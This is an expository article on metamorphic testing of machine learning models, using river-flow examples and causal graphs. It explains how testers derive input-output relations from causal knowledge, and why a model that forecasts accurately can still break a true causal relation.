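# Metamorphic testing of machine learning models with known causal relationships

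## Testing a model when the right answer is unknown

Metamorphic testing checks software, including trained machine learning models, without requiring the tester to know the correct output. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or at least an effect in a known direction, then runs the software on both inputs and compares the outputs. Hydrologists have adopted the method because many of their predictions, such as a river's flow in a warmer climate, concern conditions that nobody has yet measured.

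Ordinary testing depends on a test oracle, a way of deciding whether an output is correct. For a program that adds up invoices, a clerk with a calculator can check the total. Much scientific software has no oracle, or has one that is impractical to use, which software engineers call the oracle problem. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) quotes a 1982 description of programs that people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Machine learning models are harder still to test because they are expected to make some errors, so even an obviously wrong output does not show that there is a fault.

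The sine function is the usual example of how to test a program without knowing the right answer. Suppose a programmer has written a routine for sin(x) but has no table of sines to check it against. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, the programmer can run the routine on 1 and on π − 1, which is about 2.1416, and compare the outputs. If the routine returns 0.8415 and then 0.8391, the programmer can tell that it contains a fault without knowing the sine of either number. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) call an equation used in this way a pseudo-oracle in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers. A pseudo-oracle is weaker than a real oracle because it checks only that the two outputs agree, so a routine that returned 0.5 for every input would pass.

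### The parts of a test

The tester starts with a source input and makes a chosen change to it to get a follow-up input. The tester runs the software on both inputs and checks the outputs against a metamorphic relation ("relation" for short), a statement of how outputs must be related when inputs are related in a given way. In the sine test, the source input is 1, the change is to subtract it from π, the follow-up input is 2.1416, and the relation is that the two outputs are equal.

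Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2020), in *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application*, write the general form as

f(g(x)) = h(f(x))

where f is the software, x the source input, g the change to the input and h the change that should follow in the output. For the sine relation, g(x) = π − x and h leaves the output alone. A program for the standard deviation, an example from Xie and colleagues, shows why h is needed. Doubling every number in a list must double the standard deviation, so here h multiplies by two. Shuffling the list must leave the result as it was. Some relations link more than two runs: *PSALM* (2025) uses the formula for sin(x + y), which takes five runs of the sine routine and still requires no known value.

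Knowledge of the environment is rarely exact enough for an equation. A hydrologist may not be able to say how much more water a river will carry after 10% more rain, but can often be confident that it will not carry less. A monotonic relation expresses this kind of knowledge: raising one input never lowers (or never raises) the output. If g raises the chosen input and leaves the others alone, the relation for an input that never lowers the output is

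f(g(x)) ≥ f(x)

and the sign turns round for an input that never raises it. Because computers round numbers, and for other reasons that depend on the case, testers allow a tolerance, the size of departure from the relation that still counts as a pass. With a tolerance ε, a pair of predictions is a violation of the inequality above when f(x) − f(g(x)) is greater than ε. For the equation, it is a violation when f(g(x)) and h(f(x)) differ by more than ε.

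A change to an input can also be unsuitable for the system being tested. *Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) attaches an applicability condition to each change to deal with this. In the paper's example, adding glasses to a photograph is a reasonable test for many face recognition systems but irrelevant to automated passport control, where travellers have to remove anything that obscures the face. Violating a metamorphic relation therefore counts against a model only if the relation is true of the world and applies to the change made to the input.

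### From ordinary programs to classifiers

Chen, Cheung and Yiu named the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They complained that testers usually learned nothing more from a test once a program had passed it. They proposed using the passed test to build the next one, on the assumption that the program still contained errors. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network whose links run in both directions. Checking that a route is the shortest is difficult in a large network, but the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a, and a tester can check this by running the program again with a and b swapped.

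Chen and colleagues give another example, a faulty program for solving simultaneous equations. The program correctly solved a set of three equations, and substituting the solution back into them would have confirmed it. The researchers then swapped the order of two of the equations, which cannot change the solution, and the program failed to find it.

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to label new ones. They wrote 11 relations for two methods in Weka, a widely used machine learning package. K-nearest neighbours gives a new case the most common label among the training examples most similar to it. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each attribute as though the attributes were independent within each class. One relation is that reordering the attributes must not change the prediction.

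Xie and colleagues separated relations that follow necessarily from the algorithm, whose violation indicates a defect, from relations that a user would merely expect to hold. The k-nearest-neighbours code violated only relations of the second kind. The naive Bayes code violated necessary ones, partly because it rounded values too coarsely. They also reported as a defect a smoothing rule that gives some probability to labels absent from the training data, though a statistician might defend that rule as a design choice.

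The relations also exposed deliberately planted faults, catching 19 of 24 faulty versions of the k-nearest-neighbours code and 20 of 26 for naive Bayes. One fault made the distance calculation overwrite a running total instead of adding to it, so only the last attribute counted. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, gave this version an error rate of 1.55% on the data with the clearest differences between classes. The correct code's error rate was 0.06%, but a developer without that figure would have had little reason to worry about 1.55%. Six of the relations exposed the fault.

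### Testing the code and testing what the model has learned

The work on Weka tested the code of learning algorithms, typically by altering the training data, retraining and checking the new result. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) did much the same for image classifiers in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*. In one test, they reordered the pixels of every training and test image in the same way and retrained a support vector machine, a classifier that learns boundaries between classes. The algebra of the method guarantees that each test image gets the same class and score as before, so any difference beyond rounding means a bug. Their metamorphic relations caught 71% of the bugs they had planted.

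To test what a trained model has learned, the tester leaves the model as it is and changes only the input to a prediction. Dwarakanath and colleagues list four possible causes of a wrong response: deficient training data, a poor choice of architecture, a wrong function learned from the data, and a bug. Seca (2021) notes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that a model can behave wrongly even when its learning algorithm has no bugs. For example, the code of a general-purpose neural network does not require river flow to rise with rain. If a trained network predicts less flow after more rain, that is evidence that it describes the river poorly, but there may be no line of code to correct.

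A trained model can also violate a relation for reasons other than its training. In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) examined a model that predicts generator settings for electricity grids. The model violated each of 13 relations on at least one of five grids. One of these relations requires that renumbering a grid's connection points should only renumber the predictions. Untrained copies with random weights violated nearly the same relations, which suggests that the violations come from how the model encodes a grid.

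### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Developers usually judge a trained model by its held-out accuracy, which they measure by training on part of the data and scoring predictions on the rest. This score estimates the error on new cases that resemble the old ones. If a river's heaviest recorded storm brought 80 mm of rain, two models may give identical predictions for every storm up to 80 mm, while above that one predicts ever higher flows and the other predicts flows that level off or even fall. Both models would get the same score on any held-out storms from that record. This problem motivates *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Estimating the effects of climate change requires predictions beyond past patterns, and hydrologists cannot test such predictions against observed data.

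A good score can also hide faults within the range of the data, because scoring compares each prediction only with its own observation, not with other predictions. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of machine learning weather models, because developers score them point by point on the map, which does not guarantee that the forecasts respect physical laws. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call held-out error "necessary but incomplete" in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*. They tested a surrogate, a learned model that stands in for an expensive physical simulation, of fluid flowing past a cylinder. Its median error over one time step was about 2%, yet its predictions departed widely from mirror symmetry. They treat the symmetry check as a stress test because the conditions for exact symmetry held only approximately.

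*From Principles to Practice* reports that a satellite imagery model with strong overall accuracy violated a monotonic relation for a vegetation index in 47.2% of cases.

### Causal and hydrological terms

Metamorphic relations about rivers or the atmosphere depend on knowledge of cause and effect. A causal graph records this knowledge as a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. A simple graph for a river might have arrows from rainfall to soil wetness, from soil wetness to flow, and from rainfall to flow, because some water runs off the surface. The total effect of rainfall on flow is its effect along all these paths. Its direct effect is the part that remains when the other model inputs, here soil wetness, are held fixed.

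An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, whereas an observation only records the value it has. The difference matters when there is a confounder, a variable that affects both an input and the outcome and so produces a correlation between them that is not the input's own effect. Season is a common confounder. In many places winter brings more rain and less evaporation, both of which raise river levels, so comparing wet days with dry days in the record mixes the two effects. In a metamorphic test of rainfall, the tester intervenes on the model's input by raising the rainfall and leaving the date unchanged. The relation must therefore describe what the same intervention would do in the world, so testers derive relations from a causal graph rather than from correlations in the data.

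In river-flow modelling, a catchment is the land that drains to a given point on a river. A conceptual model represents it as linked water stores with a few calibrated parameters, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for time series, learns the link between weather and flow from records. Wi and Steinschneider (2024) acknowledge in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* that deep learning models outperform conceptual ones in a range of applications, then test how deep learning models respond to warming. Potential evapotranspiration (PET) is the evaporation and plant water use that would occur if water were not limited. Hydrologists often score a model by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's summed squared errors to those from always predicting the mean observed flow. A score of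 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the mean.

### A flood model with 10% more rain

Suppose a trained model predicts a river's peak flow from hourly rainfall and the wetness of the soil before the storm. The figures here are invented, but Yang and Chui (2021), in *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing*, and Reichert and colleagues have applied the method to actual hydrological models. The source input is a storm with 5, 20, 10 and 5 mm of rain in successive hours, 40 mm in all, and the model predicts a peak of 120 cubic metres per second (m³/s). The tester multiplies each hourly value by 1.1 and leaves the soil wetness unchanged, so the follow-up storm has 5.5, 22, 11 and 5.5 mm, or 44 mm in all.

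The relation is that the peak must not fall, and the tester sets a tolerance of 1 m³/s. The follow-up prediction reveals something about the model only if the relation is true of this catchment and applies to this change, so the tester has to consider both before running the model. The relation might not be true of the catchment if an operator upstream holds back more water when heavier rain is forecast. It applies to this change because the rain falls as rain and not snow, the larger storm is plausible, and the earlier soil wetness can be held fixed, since the storm could not have affected it.

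| Follow-up prediction (m³/s) | Change from 120 m³/s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 131 | +11 | Pass |
| 119.4 | −0.6 | Pass, within the tolerance |
| 112 | −8 | Violation |

The relation constrains only the direction of change, so a follow-up prediction of 400 m³/s would pass. A model that predicted 120 m³/s regardless of rainfall would also pass.

A violation puts a lower limit on the error, though it does not identify which of the two predictions is wrong. Nair and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their power-grid model. In the flood example, if the true peaks are y₁ for the source storm and y₂ for the follow-up storm, the source prediction is too high by 120 − y₁ and the follow-up prediction is too low by y₂ − 112. These errors add up to 8 + (y₂ − y₁), which is at least 8 if the relation is true, because y₂ is then no smaller than y₁. At least one of the predictions must therefore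 be wrong by 4 m³/s or more. If a gauge recorded a peak of 118 m³/s for the source storm, the source prediction was 2 m³/s too high, so the prediction for the heavier storm, which no gauge has measured, must be at least 6 m³/s too low.

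## From causal knowledge to testable relations

Some relations are obvious, such as that more rain should not lower a flood peak. Relations are harder to state correctly when several variables affect one another. Temperature is especially difficult because it changes both evaporation and snow. In such cases, testers can draw a causal graph first and derive the relations from it.

### A causal graph of a river basin

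One example is a river basin over one month, with all water measured as a depth in millimetres over the basin's area. "Rain" means all precipitation, frozen or not, because many river-flow models have a single input for it. "Snow" is the water still lying as snow at the end of the month, and "flow" is the water that the river carries out of the basin. A simple causal graph of the basin has six arrows. A plus sign means that raising the first variable raises the second, and a minus sign means that raising the first lowers the second.

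| Arrow | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rain → flow | + | Water runs off the land or drains through the soil |
| Rain → snow | + | In freezing weather, some of the water settles as snow |
| Temperature → snow | − | Less water falls frozen and more snow melts |
| Snow → flow | − | Water lying as snow has not reached the river |
| Temperature → PET | + | Warm air can take up more water |
| PET → flow | − | Water that evaporates does not reach the river |

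The missing arrows are assumptions too. This graph has no arrow straight from temperature to flow, so temperature can affect flow only through evaporation or snow. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) advises testers to begin with every possible arrow and delete one only when they are certain there is no direct effect. Omitting an arrow is the stronger assumption because it rules out even a tiny direct effect, whereas including one allows for an effect of any size.

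### Generating tests from the arrows

Several of the same researchers worked out how to turn a graph into tests automatically. Clark, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing with Causal Graphs*, treat a metamorphic test as a small causal experiment, in which the tester intervenes on one variable and checks whether another responds. They divide the variables into inputs, which the tester sets before a run, and observable variables, which the program computes. Suppose that a simulation of the basin takes rain and temperature as inputs and computes PET, snow and flow. The algorithm then works as follows:

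1. Take a pair of variables, x and y, where y is not an input.
2. Use the graph to find the adjustment set, which contains the variables that the tester must hold fixed to isolate the effect of x on y.
3. Draw random values for the inputs and the adjustment set. These make up the source input.
4. Give x a new random value and leave the adjustment set alone. This is the follow-up input.
5. Run the program on both. If the graph has an arrow from x to y, then y should change (a "should cause" test). If it has no such arrow, y should stay the same (a "should not cause" test).

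The basin has 12 such pairs. The six arrows give "should cause" tests, and the other six pairs, which include temperature and flow, give "should not cause" tests. In this graph, temperature affects flow only through PET and snow, so the tester holds both at their source values and checks that changing temperature leaves flow unchanged. If the tester let them vary, a correct simulation would fail the test.

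Holding PET or snow fixed means overwriting values that the program normally computes. To do this, Clark, Foster and colleagues altered the code of the programs they tested. A tester who cannot alter the code may have to leave the hidden variables out of the graph. Without PET and snow, the basin graph would need an arrow from temperature to flow to replace the paths that ran through them.

A single changed output is enough to violate a "should not cause" relation, but an unchanged output is only weak evidence that a "should cause" relation has been violated. For example, warming the basin from −20 °C to −15 °C melts no snow, but warming it from −2 °C to 3 °C melts a lot. The method is guaranteed to catch every fault that adds or removes a causal link only if the graph is perfect and every change in x changes y.

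Clark, Foster and colleagues measured how much fault detection suffers when these conditions fail. They generated 1,440 random graphs with matching programs, then planted faults that added or deleted a causal link. When they also put errors into the graphs, the share of faults caught fell in proportion to the number of wrong arrows. Leaving out a real arrow did more harm than adding a false one, because the tester then failed to hold a necessary variable fixed. Some effects also went undetected in programs with many if-then branches. For graphs of 20 variables, a single test caught almost 97% of faults in the simplest programs but only about 68% in the most complex, where ten tests caught 98%. The programs were artificial, and the researchers had no rival method for comparison.

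They also tested two real faults in widely used Java libraries. One was in a function that computes a weighted variance for part of a list, where the code mistakenly added up the weights of the whole list. The faulty version violated two of 18 relations, both concerning the inputs that mark out the part of the list to use, and the corrected version passed all 18. The other fault was in a function for formatting dates, which violated two of 12 relations. One violation exposed the fault, but the other came from a mistake in the graph. The researchers had assumed that a variable for maximum length would cut off long dates, but the program made more room for them. A violation can therefore mean that the tester has misunderstood the system, and this is just as likely when the system is a river.

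### Estimating test results from existing runs

All these tests need new runs of the program, which can take a lot of computing time. A typical large run of Covasim, an epidemic simulator that several governments used for COVID-19 policy, takes a minute or two and gives a different result each time, so a tester has to repeat every run many times. Clark, Prifling and colleagues wrote the Causal Testing Framework, a free software package, to estimate from existing runs what a metamorphic test would have found. The approach is still unusual. The 2026 review *Applications of Causality in Software Testing* found few studies that treat testing itself as a problem of causal inference.

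Old runs can be misleading because the people who made them chose the inputs for other purposes. In an invented example, earlier users ran 80 simulations of monthly average flow in a snow-free basin, and most of their hot scenarios were also wet.

| | Cool runs | Hot runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rain | 40 mm (30 runs) | 30 mm (10 runs) | −10 mm |
| High rain | 80 mm (10 runs) | 70 mm (30 runs) | −10 mm |
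| All runs | 50 mm | 60 mm | +10 mm |

Taken together, the runs suggest that warming raises the flow by 10 mm, which would violate the relation that it should not. Comparing runs with the same rain shows that warming lowers the flow by 10 mm. Statisticians call this comparison adjustment, and write the average effect of changing x from a control value x₀ to a new value x₁ as

effect = Σ P(z) × (E[y | x₁, z] − E[y | x₀, z])

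where z is the variable adjusted for (here rain), P(z) is the share of runs with each value of z, and E is the average outcome among the runs described in the brackets. Half the runs had low rain, so the effect is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−10) = −10 mm.

The framework uses the graph to select which variables to adjust for. It adjusts for rain because rain affects flow and the choice of scenario linked it to temperature. It does not adjust for PET, because temperature acts on flow through PET, and comparing only runs with equal PET would remove the effect the tester wants to measure. The framework then estimates the effect, usually by regression, and compares it with the expected one. *The Causal Testing Framework* (Foster, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes later additions, including a check that uses the stability of the estimate to assess whether the data are sufficient, and methods for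 simulations in which variables feed back on one another over time.

Clark, Prifling and colleagues tried the framework on three scientific models. One scatters random straight lines across a window and counts the polygons they form. According to published theory, doubling the density of lines should multiply the number of polygons per unit area by four, whatever the size of the window. The framework estimated factors of 2.8 to 3.7 from 1,000 existing runs, a fifth of what the conventional method used. It also found that widening the window from 1 to 2 changed the polygon density, contrary to the theory. The conventional method confirmed that the factor fell well short of four in small windows, and the researchers concluded that the relation holds only above a minimum window size. The framework's estimates were rough. When the line density doubled from 2 to 4, its estimated factor of 3.17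 was below all ten directly measured values, which ranged from 3.45 to 4.00.

The heart model simulates the electrical pulse in a heart muscle cell. The researchers expected the pulse to get shorter when any of three inputs was raised, to get longer when a fourth was raised, and to stay the same when either of two others was raised. All the relations passed on 200 runs. The expectations came from an earlier analysis of the same model, so the result shows that the framework can reproduce that analysis but does not provide new evidence about hearts.

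The researchers tested the Covasim simulator in two cases. In the first, they made 30 new runs with vaccination open to everyone and 30 with priority for the elderly. Giving priority to the elderly should have reduced the number of people vaccinated, but the simulator's count of vaccinated people was 9.7 times its population. The developers fixed the fault in the next version. In the second case, the researchers created 4,680 runs across 156 locations and gave each location its own dominant variant of the virus, which confounded the effect of transmissibility with that of location. They then estimated how much a more transmissible virus would raise infections in each place. The typical error was 5.5% when they adjusted for susceptibility and for contacts at home, school and work, compared with 20% for a simple regression without adjustment. About 200 of the runs were enough for similar accuracy,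 whereas testing every location directly would have taken 9,360 runs and at least 156 hours. These figures somewhat overstate the saving, because the researchers chose the form of their regression after varying each parameter separately and observing the response.

A trained neural network usually produces a prediction in a fraction of a second, so testers can change its inputs and rerun it. Statistical adjustment is more useful for slow physical simulations.

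### How signs combine along a path

A "should cause" test passes if the output changes at all, so a model in which more rain lowers the flow would pass. Clark, Foster and colleagues left such faults to future work. To catch them, the tester needs to know the sign of each arrow in the causal graph, which shows whether increasing the cause raises or lowers the effect.

The signs of effects multiply along a causal path. Warming raises PET (+) and higher PET lowers flow (−), so warming lowers flow along this path. If the effects are proportional, their sizes multiply too. For example, if each degree of warming raises monthly PET by 3 mm and each extra millimetre of PET lowers flow by 0.5 mm, a degree of warming lowers flow by 1.5 mm along this path.

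*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic in reverse to handle an unrecorded confounder. If z affects y only through x, and the confounder does not affect z, then dividing the total effect of z on y by the effect of z on x gives the effect of x on y. In the example, dividing −1.5 by 3 recovers −0.5.

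The path through snow has two minus signs. Warming reduces the snow, and less snow means more water in the river, so along this path warming raises flow. The two paths have opposite effects on flow, and the signs don't determine which effect is larger. In a cold month, a degree of warming might release 4 mm of water from the snow, for a net gain of 2.5 mm of flow after evaporation, while in a milder month with little snow it might release 1 mm, for a net loss of 0.5 mm. A tester who knows only the signs therefore cannot derive a directional relation for temperature in a snowy basin.

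Knowing the relative sizes of opposing effects can determine the direction of the total effect. Rain also has opposing paths in this graph, because it feeds the river directly but some of it may stay on the ground as snow. The snow cannot retain more water than fell, so extra rain should not lower the month's flow.

The effect of one variable can also depend on the level of another. Foster, Hierons and colleagues allow for this with the equation

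y = ax + bz + cxz + d

in which raising x by one unit changes y by a + cz. If a and c have opposite signs, the effect of x may change direction as z grows. In the basin, the effect of temperature depends in a similar way on how much snow there is to melt, so a relation that holds in July may be false in March.

### What raising temperature alone tests

A river-flow model may or may not take PET as an input, and this changes what a temperature test means. Consider a basin without snow, where the graph reduces to rain → flow and temperature → PET → flow. Clark, Foster and colleagues define the two effects of changing x from x₀ to x₁ as

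total effect = y(x₁) − y(x₀)

direct effect = y(x₁, z) − y(x₀, z)

where z is a variable on the path between x and y that keeps the same value in both runs. When a tester raises the temperature by 3 °C and leaves the other inputs alone, the test measures the direct effect. What counts as direct therefore depends on the list of inputs.

If the model's only inputs are rain and temperature, the test does not hold PET fixed. The model has to account for evaporation through temperature, so its predicted flow should fall as temperature rises. With the figures above, 3 °C of warming raises PET by 9 mm and lowers flow by 4.5 mm. If PET is also an input and the tester raises only temperature, the inputs describe warmer air with the same evaporative demand. Temperature affects flow only through PET, so the prediction should barely change. To test the total effect in that model, the tester also has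 to raise PET by the amount the warming would cause.

| Model inputs | Change | Expected flow |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, temperature | Temperature +3 °C | Falls |
| Rain, temperature, PET | Temperature +3 °C, PET unchanged | Barely changes |
| Rain, temperature, PET | Temperature +3 °C, PET +9 mm | Falls |
| Rain, temperature, PET | Temperature unchanged, PET +9 mm | Falls |

The same drop of 4.5 mm after warming alone is correct for the model without PET but suspicious for the model with it. The second model's prediction should barely change, but it need not stay exactly the same, because the graph is a simplification. For example, warmth can lengthen the growing season, and PET figures are estimates, so temperature may carry a little extra information about evaporation.

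In a snowy basin, raising temperature with PET fixed can still affect flow through snow, because few models take snow as an input that a tester could also hold fixed. The month's flow may therefore correctly rise. Even with software, testers must still decide which effect they mean to test. According to its documentation, the Causal Testing Framework's *causal_testing.testing.metamorphic_relation* module tests direct effects by default, so users must specify the total effect if they want to test it.

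### Kinds of relation

A relation can specify more than direction. The table lists relations in order of how much knowledge they need, starting with the least.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The output stays the same | Without snow, warming at fixed PET leaves flow unchanged |
| Direction | The output does not fall (or does not rise) | 10 mm more rain does not lower flow |
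| Bounds on size | The change stays within limits | 10 mm more rain adds between 0 and 10 mm of flow |
| Conservation | Changes in the outputs add up to the change in the input | The extra 10 mm equals the added flow, evaporation and stored water |
| Exact symmetry | The source output fixes the follow-up output completely | Mirroring a channel mirrors the flow through it |

A "no effect" relation is strict because it is an equation, but the tester only needs to know that an arrow is missing to justify it. Directional relations cover the variables that do have an effect, but they accept a response of any size. An upper bound could catch an excessive response, such as the peak of 400 m³/s in the flood example. Testers can also rank effects without measuring them exactly. Clark, Prifling and colleagues did this for the heart model by requiring four inputs to affect the pulse in a given order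 of strength.

Conservation is a stronger requirement, but a tester can check it in full only if the model predicts every term. Many neural networks for rivers predict only flow, so the tester can check only the bound in the table, which follows from conservation because evaporation and storage can absorb some of the extra rain but cannot create water. The bound holds only over a period long enough for the water to drain, and only in a basin that gains no groundwater from neighbouring basins.

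Exact symmetry constrains the output most, but it can miss faults. Li and colleagues multiplied the predictions of six versions of their fluid-flow surrogate by factors between 1.1 and 4. None of their three relations, which covered mirror symmetry, conservation and the numbering of points, detected the fault at any factor. The symmetry relation missed it because a prediction and its mirror image remain mirror images when both are doubled, for example. Earlier studies cited by Clark, Foster and colleagues also cast doubt on ranking relations by strictness. One found that equations made relatively weak tests, and another that theoretically stronger relations were not necessarily better at finding real defects.

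### Where relations come from

Theory provides the most secure relations. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best solution under constraints, a rare field in which theorems supply endless provably valid relations. It criticises the practice in other fields, where people guess relations, mine them from data or crowd-source them. Hydrology is in between, because conservation of water is as certain as any theorem, but no theorem predicts how a warm spring affects a particular river.

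Controlled experiments come closest to what a metamorphic test requires, because the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Cell biologists can do this routinely. *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* compares causal networks of three cell-signalling systems with 114, 83 and 171 published experiments in which researchers disturbed part of a system and recorded the response. A hydrologist can water a test plot but cannot warm a whole river basin by 3 °C. Experiments on a simulated basin are easy, but the real river may respond differently.

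Most causal graphs therefore rest on expert judgement. Experts can combine theory, small experiments and long experience, and they can explain why they drew each arrow. They can also be wrong, as the date-formatting case showed, or disagree with one another, though a graph makes their disagreements easy to find.

Another option is to compare places. If warmer basins turn a smaller share of their rain into flow, a hydrologist might infer that warming a basin would reduce its flow. But warmer basins may also differ in soil, plants and the timing of rain, so this evidence needs the same kind of adjustment as the old simulation runs, and nobody can be sure that every confounder was recorded. The model can also learn similar misleading correlations from its training data, and a relation taken from the same data would then contain the same error. Relations mined from a program's own runs have this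 weakness too, because they reproduce any faults in the program. Hiremath and colleagues, who search for relations automatically in an ocean model, acknowledge that explaining the results as symmetries of the real ocean is a challenge.

Language models are the newest source of metamorphic relations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?*, asked two of OpenAI's models to propose relations for 37 programs. 34% of GPT-3.5's candidates and 50% of GPT-4's were valid. More than four-fifths of the valid relations were new to the literature, so the models were not just repeating known answers. Both models date from 2023, and current ones would probably do better.

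In results from 2026, the share of proposed relations judged valid depends heavily on who checks them. Li and colleagues had three language models propose 25 relations for their fluid-flow surrogate, then screened them against explicit conditions for validity. Four qualified as proper tests and two as approximate stress tests, 13 failed, and six needed more evidence. In a separate trial, a panel judged seven of eight candidates valid, but its members agreed little more than would be expected by chance. The judges in both trials were also language models, which is a weakness because *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) reports that GPT-4 consistently gave its own relations for a set of basic programs full marks for correctness, while human experts' scores were notably different.

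Better instructions and human review seem to help language models propose metamorphic relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a method in which the model checks its own proposals and then revises them after expert feedback. For a program used in the safety design of thermal-hydraulic systems, the method produced all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

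Language models can also write relations in the causal form that a river model needs. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) uses them to derive tests for a simulated oil cooler on a ship's engine from the cooler's written specification. In one relation, raising the engine load must make the oil hotter if the target oil temperature and the temperature and flow of the incoming cooling water stay the same. A separate language model checks each proposed relation for causal validity, among other things. The cooler's specification lists its inputs and describes how they affect its outputs. A river basin has no such document, so a hydrologist still has to decide whether a proposed relation is true of the river.

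## Why an accurate model can break a true causal relation

A well-trained model can violate a true causal relation. Training fits the model to associations between inputs and outcomes in the data, whereas a causal relation describes how the outcome would change if something changed one of those inputs. The association and the causal effect can differ in size and even in direction.

### Prediction and intervention

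Many models learn by minimising squared error. Suppose three days in a river's record have the same inputs but flows of 10, 20 and 60 m³/s. The single prediction with the smallest total squared error is their average, 30 m³/s. With enough data, a flexible model trained in this way therefore approaches

E[Y | X = x]

which is the average outcome Y among the cases where the inputs X happened to have the values x. Choosing models by NSE, which also rewards small squared errors, favours the same average.

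A causal relation concerns a different average:

E[Y | do(X = x)]

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets X to x. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) uses students' grades to illustrate how this differs from observing that X = x. If studying longer raises grades, a teacher can use the grades to estimate how long each student studied. But giving a student a few extra points does not change how long the student has already studied.

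When there is a confounder z, the two averages are

E[Y | X = x] = Σ P(z | x) × E[Y | x, z]

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ P(z) × E[Y | x, z]

The formulas for observing x and for intervening on x differ only in how they weight the values of z. Among the cases where x was observed, some values of z are more common than usual because z helped to produce x. Setting x from outside does not change z, so each value of z keeps its overall frequency. The formula for intervention is the same adjustment testers apply to old simulation runs.

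A metamorphic test usually raises one input and holds the model's other inputs fixed. Zhao and Hastie explain when a well-trained model's average response to such a change equals the causal effect:

- The other inputs account for every confounder.
- The changed input does not affect any of the other inputs. If it does, the test measures at best a direct effect, as *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) also points out.
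- The outcome does not affect the changed input, as study time affects grades in the teacher's case.

Giving the model every available variable to account for confounders can introduce false associations. For example, rain and dam releases both raise the water level at a gauge. Among days with the same level, those with more rain must have had smaller releases, so a model that takes the level as an input may link rain with smaller releases even if the two are unrelated.

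The data must also contain the combinations of inputs that the test creates, a condition statisticians call positivity. If the record contains no warm days with low evaporation, a model cannot learn from it what happens on such days.

A good score cannot confirm most of these conditions. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model to predict house prices in 506 areas around Boston, then varied the nitrogen oxide level given to the models as input. Predicted prices hardly changed until the level was high, and then dropped. To interpret this as the effect of pollution, Zhao and Hastie had to assume that pollution does not influence the other inputs, such as crime, and that no confounder is missing. They left open whether the drop was causal.

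### A missing input can reverse the sign

An invented river shows how a confounder can mislead even the best possible predictor. Its flow follows

flow = −1·T + 3·W

where T is temperature and W is the wetness of the soil, all measured as departures from their averages. Warming lowers the flow. The river has a monsoon climate, in which the warm season is also the wet one, so wetness is on average 0.5 higher for each unit of temperature. The season produces this pattern, and warmth does not itself wet the soil. Nobody has measured wetness, so the model's only input is temperature. On days with temperature T, the average flow is

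−1·T + 3 × 0.5·T = +0.5·T

The best predictor therefore has a coefficient of +0.5. It describes the record correctly, because warmer days do have higher flows on average.

On a typical day with T = 2 and W = 1, the true flow is −2 + 3 = 1, and the model also predicts 1. If a tester raises the temperature input to 3, the model predicts 1.5. In the world, the same intervention would leave the wetness at 1 and reduce the flow to 0. The model therefore violates the relation that warming does not raise flow, even though that relation is true of this river and applies to this change.

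More data would not help, because the model has already learned the correct average. Correcting the sign would make its forecasts much worse. If temperature has a standard deviation of 1 and wetness varies around 0.5·T with a standard deviation of one-twelfth, the predictor with the wrong sign has an NSE of 0.8. A model with the correct causal coefficient of −1 would have an NSE of −6.4, far worse than always predicting the mean. A model could both forecast accurately and respond correctly to warming only if it had a measurement of wetness or of something closely related to it.

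### Inputs that move together

A model can also go wrong when no input is missing. In another invented river, flow depends only on PET:

flow = −2·PET

The model takes both PET and temperature as inputs, and on a suitable scale the two were equal on every day in the record. Many formulas therefore fit the record perfectly, including the three below.

| Model | Both inputs rise by 1 | Only T rises by 1 | Only PET rises by 1 |
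|---|---|---|---|
| −2·PET | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −2·T | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −4·PET + 2·T | −2 | +2 | −4 |

Held-out data from the same record cannot distinguish between these models, because every day in it belongs in the "both inputs" column. Any two coefficients that add up to −2 fit equally well. The record lacks positivity because it contains no day on which temperature and PET differed.

A test that raises only temperature does separate the models, but how well depends on the relation it checks. Only −4·PET + 2·T violates the relation that warming at fixed PET does not raise flow. Both that model and −2·T violate the stricter relation that warming at fixed PET has no effect on flow.

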